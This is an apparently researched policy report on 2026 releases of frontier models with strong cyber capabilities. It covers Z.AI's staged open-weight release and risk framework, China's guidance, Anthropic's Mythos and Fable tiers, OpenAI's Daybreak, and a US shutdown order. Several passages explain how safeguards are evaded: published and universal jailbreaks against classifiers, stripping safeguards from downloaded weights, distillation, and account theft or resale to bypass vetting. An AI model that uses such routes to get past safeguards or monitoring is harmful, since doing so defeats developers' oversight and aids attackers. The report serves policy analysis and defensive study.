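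Kimi K3 drew a strong political reaction. In late July the White House raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models. RedMonk reports that by the end of the following week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the releases of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 that Chinese officials did not consider open distribution of those models an unacceptable risk.

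### The framework Z.AI helped to write

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which gives guidance to developers of open models near the frontier. It adapts an existing framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, replacing the steps that assume the developer still controls the model after release. It has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the risk, mitigating it and governing the process.

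The thresholds depend on four dimensions.

- Deployment environment is where and under what oversight people use the model. For a downloaded model, that can be anything from a hospital to a criminal's server.
- Threat source is who or what could cause harm. It includes accidents and misaligned behaviour as well as attackers.
- Enabling capability is what the model can do without safeguards, with most attention to the abilities whose absence would stop an attack.
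- Societal resilience is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because companies patch software quickly or DNA suppliers screen their orders.

A model crosses a threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next, if defences had improved. Tse and colleagues assign no units to the dimensions and recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each.

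Under threat source, they divide potential users into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can retrain the model fully and build agents around it, and well-resourced actors have money and data comparable to the model developer's. An open release reaches all four groups at once. One group can also help another, as when a professional team strips the safeguards and uploads the result for ordinary users.

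### Why open weights get a lower threshold

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower capability than a hosted one, because publication removes filters and account bans, and because attackers can fine-tune the model to be more capable than the released version.

These adjustments are separate, and a developer has to count each of them exactly once. Suppose it would host a model that scores up to 80 on a hacking test. It estimates that hostile fine-tuning could add 10 points, and it wants another 15 points of caution because nobody will filter requests or close accounts once the weights are open. If the developer tests the model as released, the limit for open weights is 55. If it tests a version that it has already fine-tuned for attack, the score includes the 10 points, so the limit should be 65. Applying the limit of 65 to the model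 as released would understate the danger by leaving out the effect of fine-tuning.

The numbers in this example are invented because Tse and colleagues supply none. They refer readers to the earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for the "red lines" that mark unacceptable outcomes. They don't state how much lower an open model's threshold should be, so a developer can follow their reasoning and still choose almost any margin. Outsiders would struggle to show that the developer had chosen wrongly.

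The framework is more definite about testing. Before release, developers should simulate the full range of tampering, including fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights and merging with other models, and auditors should have full access to the weights. The intensity of testing depends on how the model compares with closed ones:

- a model that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring;
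- a model level with the frontier needs standardised evaluations;
- a model well below the frontier needs only simplified ones.

GLM-5.3 would fall into different groups depending on which skill is used to classify it. It narrowly led the closed models at finding flaws but trailed them at exploiting those flaws. A cautious developer would use the skill that puts the model in the strictest group, but Tse and colleagues don't address cases where skills point to different groups.

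They do close a gap in the European and American rules. Developers should repeat the affected tests after any material change, including a change in "the release mode", so a company that launches a model through an API and later publishes the same weights would have to test again. The EU's code is ambiguous on this point, and California and New York require no new report.

### Green, yellow and red zones

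| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reported problems |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and by hosting platforms | Releases in stages, admits vetted researchers, limits access to certain uses, or offers an API while it evaluates release of the weights |
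| Red | The model crosses a red line in some field | Suspends or postpones the release until it has re-evaluated the model |

The green zone is demanding because modified versions of the model must be acceptable as well as the original. The yellow zone is harder to apply because most of its controls disappear when the weights become public. A staged release that ends in a full download is therefore safe only if the model qualifies as green by then. Tse and colleagues do not specify what evidence would justify moving a model from yellow to green. The passage of time should not be enough unless defenders have used it to prepare.

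The paper uses GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing among release channels but doesn't assign it to a zone. According to the paper, vetted partners evaluated the model first, broader access and an API followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The only citation for this account is Z.AI's post on X of 14 August, 11 days before the weights appeared, so it can show what Z.AI planned but not whether the evaluations were finished or what they found.

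Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.AI and the other five for Concordia AI, so Z.AI helped write a standard that presents the company's own release as good practice. Wagner, who had praised the delay in August, is among those thanked for comments. Developers' participation is useful because they know things about releases that outsiders don't. The framework also calls for more than Z.AI has shown it did. But neither the framework nor Wagner's praise is independent confirmation that the release was safe.

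Another weakness is that Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that openness makes worse. They found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk, and promise to add it if evidence appears. Brammer had judged in 2023 that wider access makes the loss of human oversight more likely. There is also reason to expect some effect, because a developer can't shut down a misbehaving agent that runs on published weights.

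The idea of releasing open weights in stages predates GLM-5.3. Two weeks earlier, the American company Thinking Machines Lab, which makes the open model Inkling, published a policy called *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Tse and colleagues cite it in support of opening access gradually, so that developers and defenders can watch how people adopt the model at each step. This monitoring is a reason to space the steps far enough apart for someone to notice a problem, which is difficult when they all fit into 11 days.

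### What China asks of open-source developers

China's main guidance on AI safety, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out three weeks after the GLM-5.3 weights. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released it on 14 September under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to the state news agency (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The framework's preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that models show signs of improving themselves at an accelerating pace.

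Under the document, as Tse and colleagues summarise it, open-source developers should work more closely with open-source communities on shared rules. They should also disclose a model's risks, specify prohibited uses, and make clear which security obligations come with a download. *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview republished by 华侨网, also singles out the prohibited uses of downloaded open models. These requests cover what users may do and must know, though users can ignore a list of prohibited uses as easily as a licence. The requests don't include criteria for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish.

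Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework puts more weight than earlier versions on grading risks and matching safety measures to the grade, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website (央广网). An expert quoted there describes an evaluation system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Companies should also build safety into every step from a product's design to its withdrawal. A developer that releases open weights can withdraw only the copies it still hosts.

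The framework is guidance, not law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in the republished interview that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. China added AI export controls in the autumn, but Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, in October that these were "not the end of open weight".

### How far open models lag, and what a delay can buy

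The best open models trail the best closed ones by months. RedMonk judges that closed models became markedly more useful in November 2025 and that open models reached the same level in April 2026 or that summer, depending on the standard, a lag of at least five months. The gap varies with the test. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 in August, against 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On the Vals Index, which RedMonk considers closer to practical agent work, Opus 5 led and Kimi K3 came tenth.

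An average lag hides differences between skills. In August, GLM-5.3 matched closed models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. A government that expected open models to gain every dangerous skill half a year after closed ones would have been wrong about finding flaws. These comparisons also leave out closed models that companies keep for internal use, so they understate how far open models trail the true frontier.

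The lag gives defenders a head start only if they can use the closed models. A large software company may have months to search its own code with a stronger tool before attackers can download something similar. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source library may have no access to such a tool, which was Z.AI's main argument against restricting cyber models to selected organisations. Z.AI's 11-day delay adds only about 7% to a five-month head start.

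Even a short delay has some uses. The developer can finish its tests and still cancel the release. It can also watch what customers of the hosted version try to do, although a patient attacker will wait for the download. Defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before everyone has it, which raises what Tse and colleagues call societal resilience. The delay matters most when a model is well ahead of other open ones, as GLM-5.3 was at building attacks, because it offers no protection if attackers can already download something equally good.

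A delay doesn't make the weights safer once they are published, because an attacker who downloads them on day 12 gets the same model that partners received on day one. Two weeks is also little time for repairs. Someone has to confirm each reported flaw, then write and distribute a fix, and users have to install it. With more than 1,000 serious findings across hundreds of projects, many systems would still have been vulnerable on 25 August.

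Z.AI could have tied the release to progress on those repairs instead of a date. For example, it could have promised to publish the weights once maintainers had fixed a stated share of the serious flaws in its ledger, with a maximum wait so that unresponsive projects could not block the release indefinitely. Outsiders could then have checked whether the delay had given maintainers enough time to fix the flaws.

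## Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and access for vetted users

Z.AI first gave its model to a few security partners and released it for public download 11 days later. Anthropic had faced a similar problem in April 2026, when its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, turned out to be unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so it could widen access over several months and adjust the safeguards as it learned. It began with about 50 chosen organisations. By December, a freelance bug hunter with a passport and a paid account could apply for the latest Mythos model and expect an answer in about two days.

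### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April without putting it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

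Anthropic limited the model to its Project Glasswing programme. The launch partners were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic chose the partners because their systems make up a large share of what attackers can target worldwide. If Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits.

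Partners had to use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code and testing their own networks. They accessed it through Anthropic's API or a cloud service. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

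Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. Moving to the next stage therefore depended on a working safeguard, whereas Z.AI had set a date for its next stage.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet its security requirements. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported that the new organisations were spread over 15 countries. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program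 to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

### Whether the evidence supported the restriction

Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound powerful, so outside tests matter. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps (AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). But the institute could not determine whether the model could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

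The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes discovering flaws from developing exploits for them, two skills that Anthropic had treated as one in its announcement.

To compare models' ability to develop exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and measured each model against the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Sceptics had objected that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had gone on sale without a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that the models appeared tied because some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and because both models scored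 close to the maximum on several older tests.

The evidence on discovery is much weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded high-severity and critical flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. This is a single case, and the earlier scans made it a hard one. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

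This split makes the April decision look more justified than the headline claims do. Attackers need a working exploit, but defenders can often fix a flaw without one. If the model improved mostly at building exploits, the restriction withheld more from attackers than from defenders, who could still search their code with models already on sale. Defenders outside the programme did lose a model that could confirm a suspected flaw was real by building an exploit for it, which saves maintainers time.

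Epoch AI expected that if these abilities became widely available, everyone would have to patch software much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. That supports a delay, but only a short one, because other models catch up within a year with a model that is seven months ahead of the trend. By August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly caught up in the exploit scores that Z.AI published.

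### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards, while everyone else could use Fable 5, which had new classifiers. For either one, Anthropic charged $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens. Mythos Preview had cost two and a half times as much.

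According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 was modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore gave the public a slightly stronger model than the one it had withheld nine weeks earlier, and justified the release entirely by the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from finding no safeguard sufficient to selling a public version.

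The classifiers watch for risky requests and for attempts to get round the safeguards. When they flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead of Fable 5, and the user is told. In its launch post, Anthropic describes three areas that they cover:

- Cybersecurity. The classifiers cover exploits and also the other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it.
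- Biology and chemistry. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Fable 5 hands over most requests in these fields.
- Distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic worries that a competitor could copy Fable 5's abilities this way and release them without safeguards.

Anthropic said it made its biology restrictions so broad because it was concerned about well-funded attackers doing high-risk research and because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapies. They beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. A similar ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

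Sending a flagged request to a weaker model inconveniences the user less than refusing it, and makes the remaining risk easier to describe. The answer comes from a model that Anthropic already considered safe enough to sell, and the system card reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The added risk comes from requests that the classifiers miss.

How many harmful requests the safeguards miss depends on how hard people try to evade them. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks, but nobody was trying to evade the safeguards. In a separate test, an outside partner found that it complied with no harmful single-message requests, even when the partner tried 30 published jailbreaks. An external bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request,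 but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks entirely. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can detect and stop an attacker before they use one on a large scale, which is possible only because Anthropic hosts the model.

### What the classifiers cost legitimate users

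At launch the classifiers intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic said that in the other sessions Fable 5 performed practically as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic had set the classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner, and acknowledged that they would catch harmless requests.

The classifiers affect some users more than the average suggests. A novelist may never trigger one, while a biologist could lose access to Fable 5 for most of a day's work. Most of the people affected are probably harmless. If one session in a thousand were malicious, and the classifiers caught every one while flagging 5% of all sessions, 98% of the flagged sessions would be innocent. The true share of malicious sessions is unknown, but a high proportion of innocent sessions among those flagged is hard to avoid when attackers are rare and the filter is broad.

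Vetting can restore access for some of those people without opening it to everyone. Anthropic planned to let a small number of life scientists use the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards while keeping the cyber safeguards on. Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, need only the cyber safeguards lifted. If each user has safeguards lifted only in their own field, a vetting mistake exposes only that field.

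### Thirty days of records

Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. Previously, it had agreed to store nothing for some business customers. The company says it will not train models on this data, will log each time an employee views it, and will delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

The records help catch an attacker who splits a job into dozens of innocent-looking questions. A filter on single requests can't detect the pattern, so someone has to look at the questions together. The records also help Anthropic find harmless requests that the classifiers flagged by mistake.

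Storing prompts for a month is itself a risk for a bank or a hospital. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns business customers that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now adjacent concepts. Anthropic has since exempted some organisations and is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control.

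### From Glasswing to three tiers

A federal order interrupted access to both models in June. In August, after access resumed, Anthropic extended Mythos 5's cyber abilities to more defenders through security companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers.

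Anthropic made a larger change on 6 October, when it rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program. The programme previously had a single level, which loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, and Glasswing members move into the highest. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which covers models up to Mythos 5.2, the current version.

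| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
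| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Some uses are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data. The tiers change only the cyber safeguards, so the biology classifiers still apply to an approved penetration tester.

In April, almost nobody had access to Mythos. Now a Defense user and a Specialized user can work with the same Mythos 5.2 under different classifiers, so the name is a poor guide to what a person can do with the model. The public counterpart is Fable 5.2. In effect, Anthropic now chooses which uses to unlock for each person rather than who gets the model. That seems a better fit for proportionate release, since someone who analyses malware gets what the job needs without also getting help to attack a power grid.

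### OpenAI's route through identity checks

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was already on sale. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the same request to find vulnerabilities in some code may come from its owner or from an attacker. A filter that checks only the request will therefore hinder honest users or miss dishonest ones, so OpenAI decided to take the user's identity into account.

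A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding its own trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, for vetted users in the highest tiers. In an apparent criticism of Glasswing, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and favours objective criteria and automated identity checks over manual selection.

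OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak, and since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and code review, and individuals can apply. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and advanced vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply.

The difference between the tiers is large, because OpenAI has two layers of safeguards. One layer screens requests from outside the model, and the other is the model's own training to refuse. When it launched the tiers, OpenAI said that Blue removed the outer layer from GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading general model at the time. Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each arrangement completed a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login:

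| Arrangement | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Passing the Blue check gives a user almost no benefit for this kind of work. This fits Blue's purpose, because these are mostly attackers' tasks, but it leaves an independent researcher who develops exploits for a living with no ordinary way to get access to the tool. OpenAI wrote the test, which measures whether the model answers, not whether the answer works.

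OpenAI restricts its newest models the most. According to its current guide to Daybreak, Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship, which requires Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval in addition to Red. In August, OpenAI delayed the first Astra after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

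The difference in how widely Anthropic and OpenAI offer access has partly reversed. In April, Anthropic hand-picked its users while OpenAI invited thousands to apply. As of December, a verified individual can use Anthropic's latest Mythos model with loosened safeguards, but can use OpenAI's latest flagship only with standard safeguards. It is hard to compare how much the lower tiers unlock because the companies have not given them the same test.

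### What it takes to run restricted access

To restrict a model to vetted users, a developer has to set up something like a small licensing office. The two programmes now look broadly similar.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility of individuals | Paid plan; lowest tier only | Aged 18 or over, paid plan, supported region; lowest tier only |
| Identity check | Government photo ID and possibly a live selfie; organisations add their registration details | Identity verification for individuals; organisations give company details and the applicant shows government ID |
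| Account security | Applicants attest to controls that get stricter with each tier | Individuals must register a physical security key |
| Records | Kept by default, with exemptions | Approval does not include an exemption from data retention |
| Withdrawal | Anthropic may narrow or end access at its sole discretion if it sees violations | OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund |
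| After a refusal | Reapply after seven days | Try again if the system offers another attempt; support staff can't override the result |

Proof of identity doesn't show what someone intends, so Anthropic asks applicants for the higher tiers for evidence of a legitimate job. An established testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A company's in-house team needs proof of a security programme, confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and evidence of the testers' skill. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, and says that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

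Anthropic may refuse an applicant for reasons unrelated to the applicant's honesty. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the legal environment where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, since these applicants are more likely to pass the capability on or put it to another use.

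An attacker who can't pass the check may try to steal an account from someone who has. OpenAI therefore requires individuals to use a physical key that nobody can copy. Anthropic requires Defense users to replace API keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys from them on 15 December. Red Team applicants must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. An organisation that exceeds its seat limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within it. The developers rely on applicants' own statements for much of this, although a false statement gives them grounds to end the agreement.

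Resale could also bypass the check, because a vetted firm could build a product that passes unvetted customers' requests to the model. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service and doesn't yet approve products in which customers can prompt the model. It allows managed services, in which the vetted firm's staff operate the model and the customer sees only the finished report. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for partners. Managed services are effectively a separate access mode, because the customer benefits from the model without sending it requests.

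Logging conflicts with customers' wish for privacy. Anthropic's programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support this, so for now the programme is open on Bedrock only to organisations that have an exemption from data retention. Anthropic therefore sees the least of what its most trusted customers do, which is reasonable only if the earlier checks on them were good.

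A developer can revoke a user's access within minutes by closing the account, but it can't take back an exploit that the user has already saved, so it also needs to monitor use live. OpenAI's contract terms for organisations require customers to report any suspected misuse of their access immediately and to tell the company if the facts in their application change.

Appeals are the least developed part of vetted access. OpenAI has acknowledged that a technical fault removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access. In its troubleshooting guide, it tells them to reapply but warns that approval is not guaranteed. One user wrote in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that he had held access for more than a month, lost it to the fault, reapplied as instructed and was then judged ineligible. In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite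 Persona Success*, support told a security researcher that the process "does not support retries or appeals". He said Anthropic had verified him instantly.

These two complaints don't establish an error rate, and the current guide does allow some people another attempt, but they show a weakness in OpenAI's argument for automation. Objective checks avoid the favouritism of manual selection, but somebody needs the authority to correct their mistakes. Reapplying can't replace an appeal if the system makes the same mistake. A developer could let a reviewer who took no part in the first decision see the evidence and overrule the system. Publishing the number of refusals and reversals would let outsiders judge how often the checks fail.

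### Whether vetting favours large firms

Critics of Glasswing complained that AI companies were now deciding who could compete in cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also pointed out that selective access lets the labs earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from attackers, at a time when both labs were considering going public.

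The April list partly supports the complaint. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American policy institute IAPS, describes the programme as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". This leaves out the Linux Foundation and the 40 or so other organisations, but most of the named partners were very large companies. Starting with them was reasonable because they maintain the software that everyone else runs. That reason is weaker for security vendors, whose smaller rivals do the same work and lost customers' attention while waiting for access.

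The October rules are fairer to small firms but still favour larger ones. A testing firm without accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, advertises its services publicly, employs two certified testers and can produce a recent report or client reference. A two-person company could meet these conditions, but a researcher working alone could not qualify for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, whatever their record. Background checks, managed devices and staff to fill in the forms also cost a small firm proportionately more.

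Some of this bias is unavoidable with this method. A developer that can't observe intentions has to rely on evidence that is hard to fake, and large organisations have more of it. The developer could reduce the bias by accepting other evidence of this kind, such as a long public record of responsibly reported flaws. Anthropic already treats a recent credit for finding a flaw as a point in favour of a testing firm, so extending this to individuals would be a small change.

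### Defenders outside the programme

Glasswing partners pass on much of the benefit of using Mythos through software updates. A clinic that doesn't use Mythos is still safer once its operating system has fewer vulnerabilities. According to ITPro, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started an initiative for open-source projects, Patch the Planet, and more than 30 had joined by June, including curl, Go and Python.

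Updates don't help with software an organisation wrote for itself or a network it set up badly. Outsiders depend on the public models for these problems. Anthropic says these models still review code, find flaws in a user's own source code and sort security alerts, but that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or exploit testing. In August, Axios reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

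The gap is most serious during an attack, as Hugging Face found in July when leading American models refused to help it investigate one. Even a two-day review, quick by licensing standards, is slow for a firm with an intruder in its network. Organisations would benefit from applying before they need access, and developers could offer temporary emergency access that is monitored more closely and expires automatically.

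Access also depends on location. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and Anthropic reviews Specialized applications with the US government. A grid operator in a country that the US distrusts may wait a long time, even though power cuts there would hurt civilians just as much.

The argument for restriction also weakens as other models catch up. In April, keeping Mythos Preview from the public denied attackers help they could not easily get elsewhere. After Z.AI published GLM-5.3 in August, attackers could download a model that was comparably good at finding flaws, though not yet at exploiting them. From then on, refusing to help defenders find and check flaws did little to hinder attackers, but withholding the strongest exploit tools still made sense. Anthropic's October tiers roughly follow this distinction, since Defense Access covers checking flaws but not developing exploits, which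 requires Red Team Access.

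## Federal control of access to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, officially advised against restricting open weights for the time being. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), was prepared under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The report assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models and older technology. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

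President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and promised lighter regulation. But in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw two models. Both were closed, hosted models, so Anthropic could still correct mistakes after release.

### What the June order set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework.

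The classified benchmark assesses how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define the term further. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Under the EU's code of practice, by contrast, developers must consider four kinds of risk.

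The framework is voluntary and has three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

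This arrangement resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing with a government stage added at the start. The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release. The order doesn't specify how long the partner stage should last or what a developer must show before it ends, so a model could reach the public a day after it reaches partners or several months later.

Under Clause 3(c), Section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new act of Congress to create one lawfully. The clause applies only to Section 3, so agencies could still use powers that Congress had given them for other purposes, as the Commerce Department soon did.

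The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ways a voluntary review could miss dangerous models. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find problems. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models could also attract attackers.

### How a limit on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

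| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5); vetted partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both | No customers |
| 26 June | The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations; OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 | Approved organisations (Mythos 5); a small group of partners (GPT-5.6) |
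| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted its controls | As before |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | Users worldwide (Fable 5); the approved organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 8 July | Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 | The public, once OpenAI launched it |

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), it ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued the government for its records, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

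Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not their nationality. Even the identity checks that Anthropic now runs for vetted cyber users might not establish nationality, because a driving licence can prove who someone is without proving citizenship. Developers have a practical reason to build controls that separate users into groups before anyone demands them, because without such controls they may have to apply a partial restriction to everyone.

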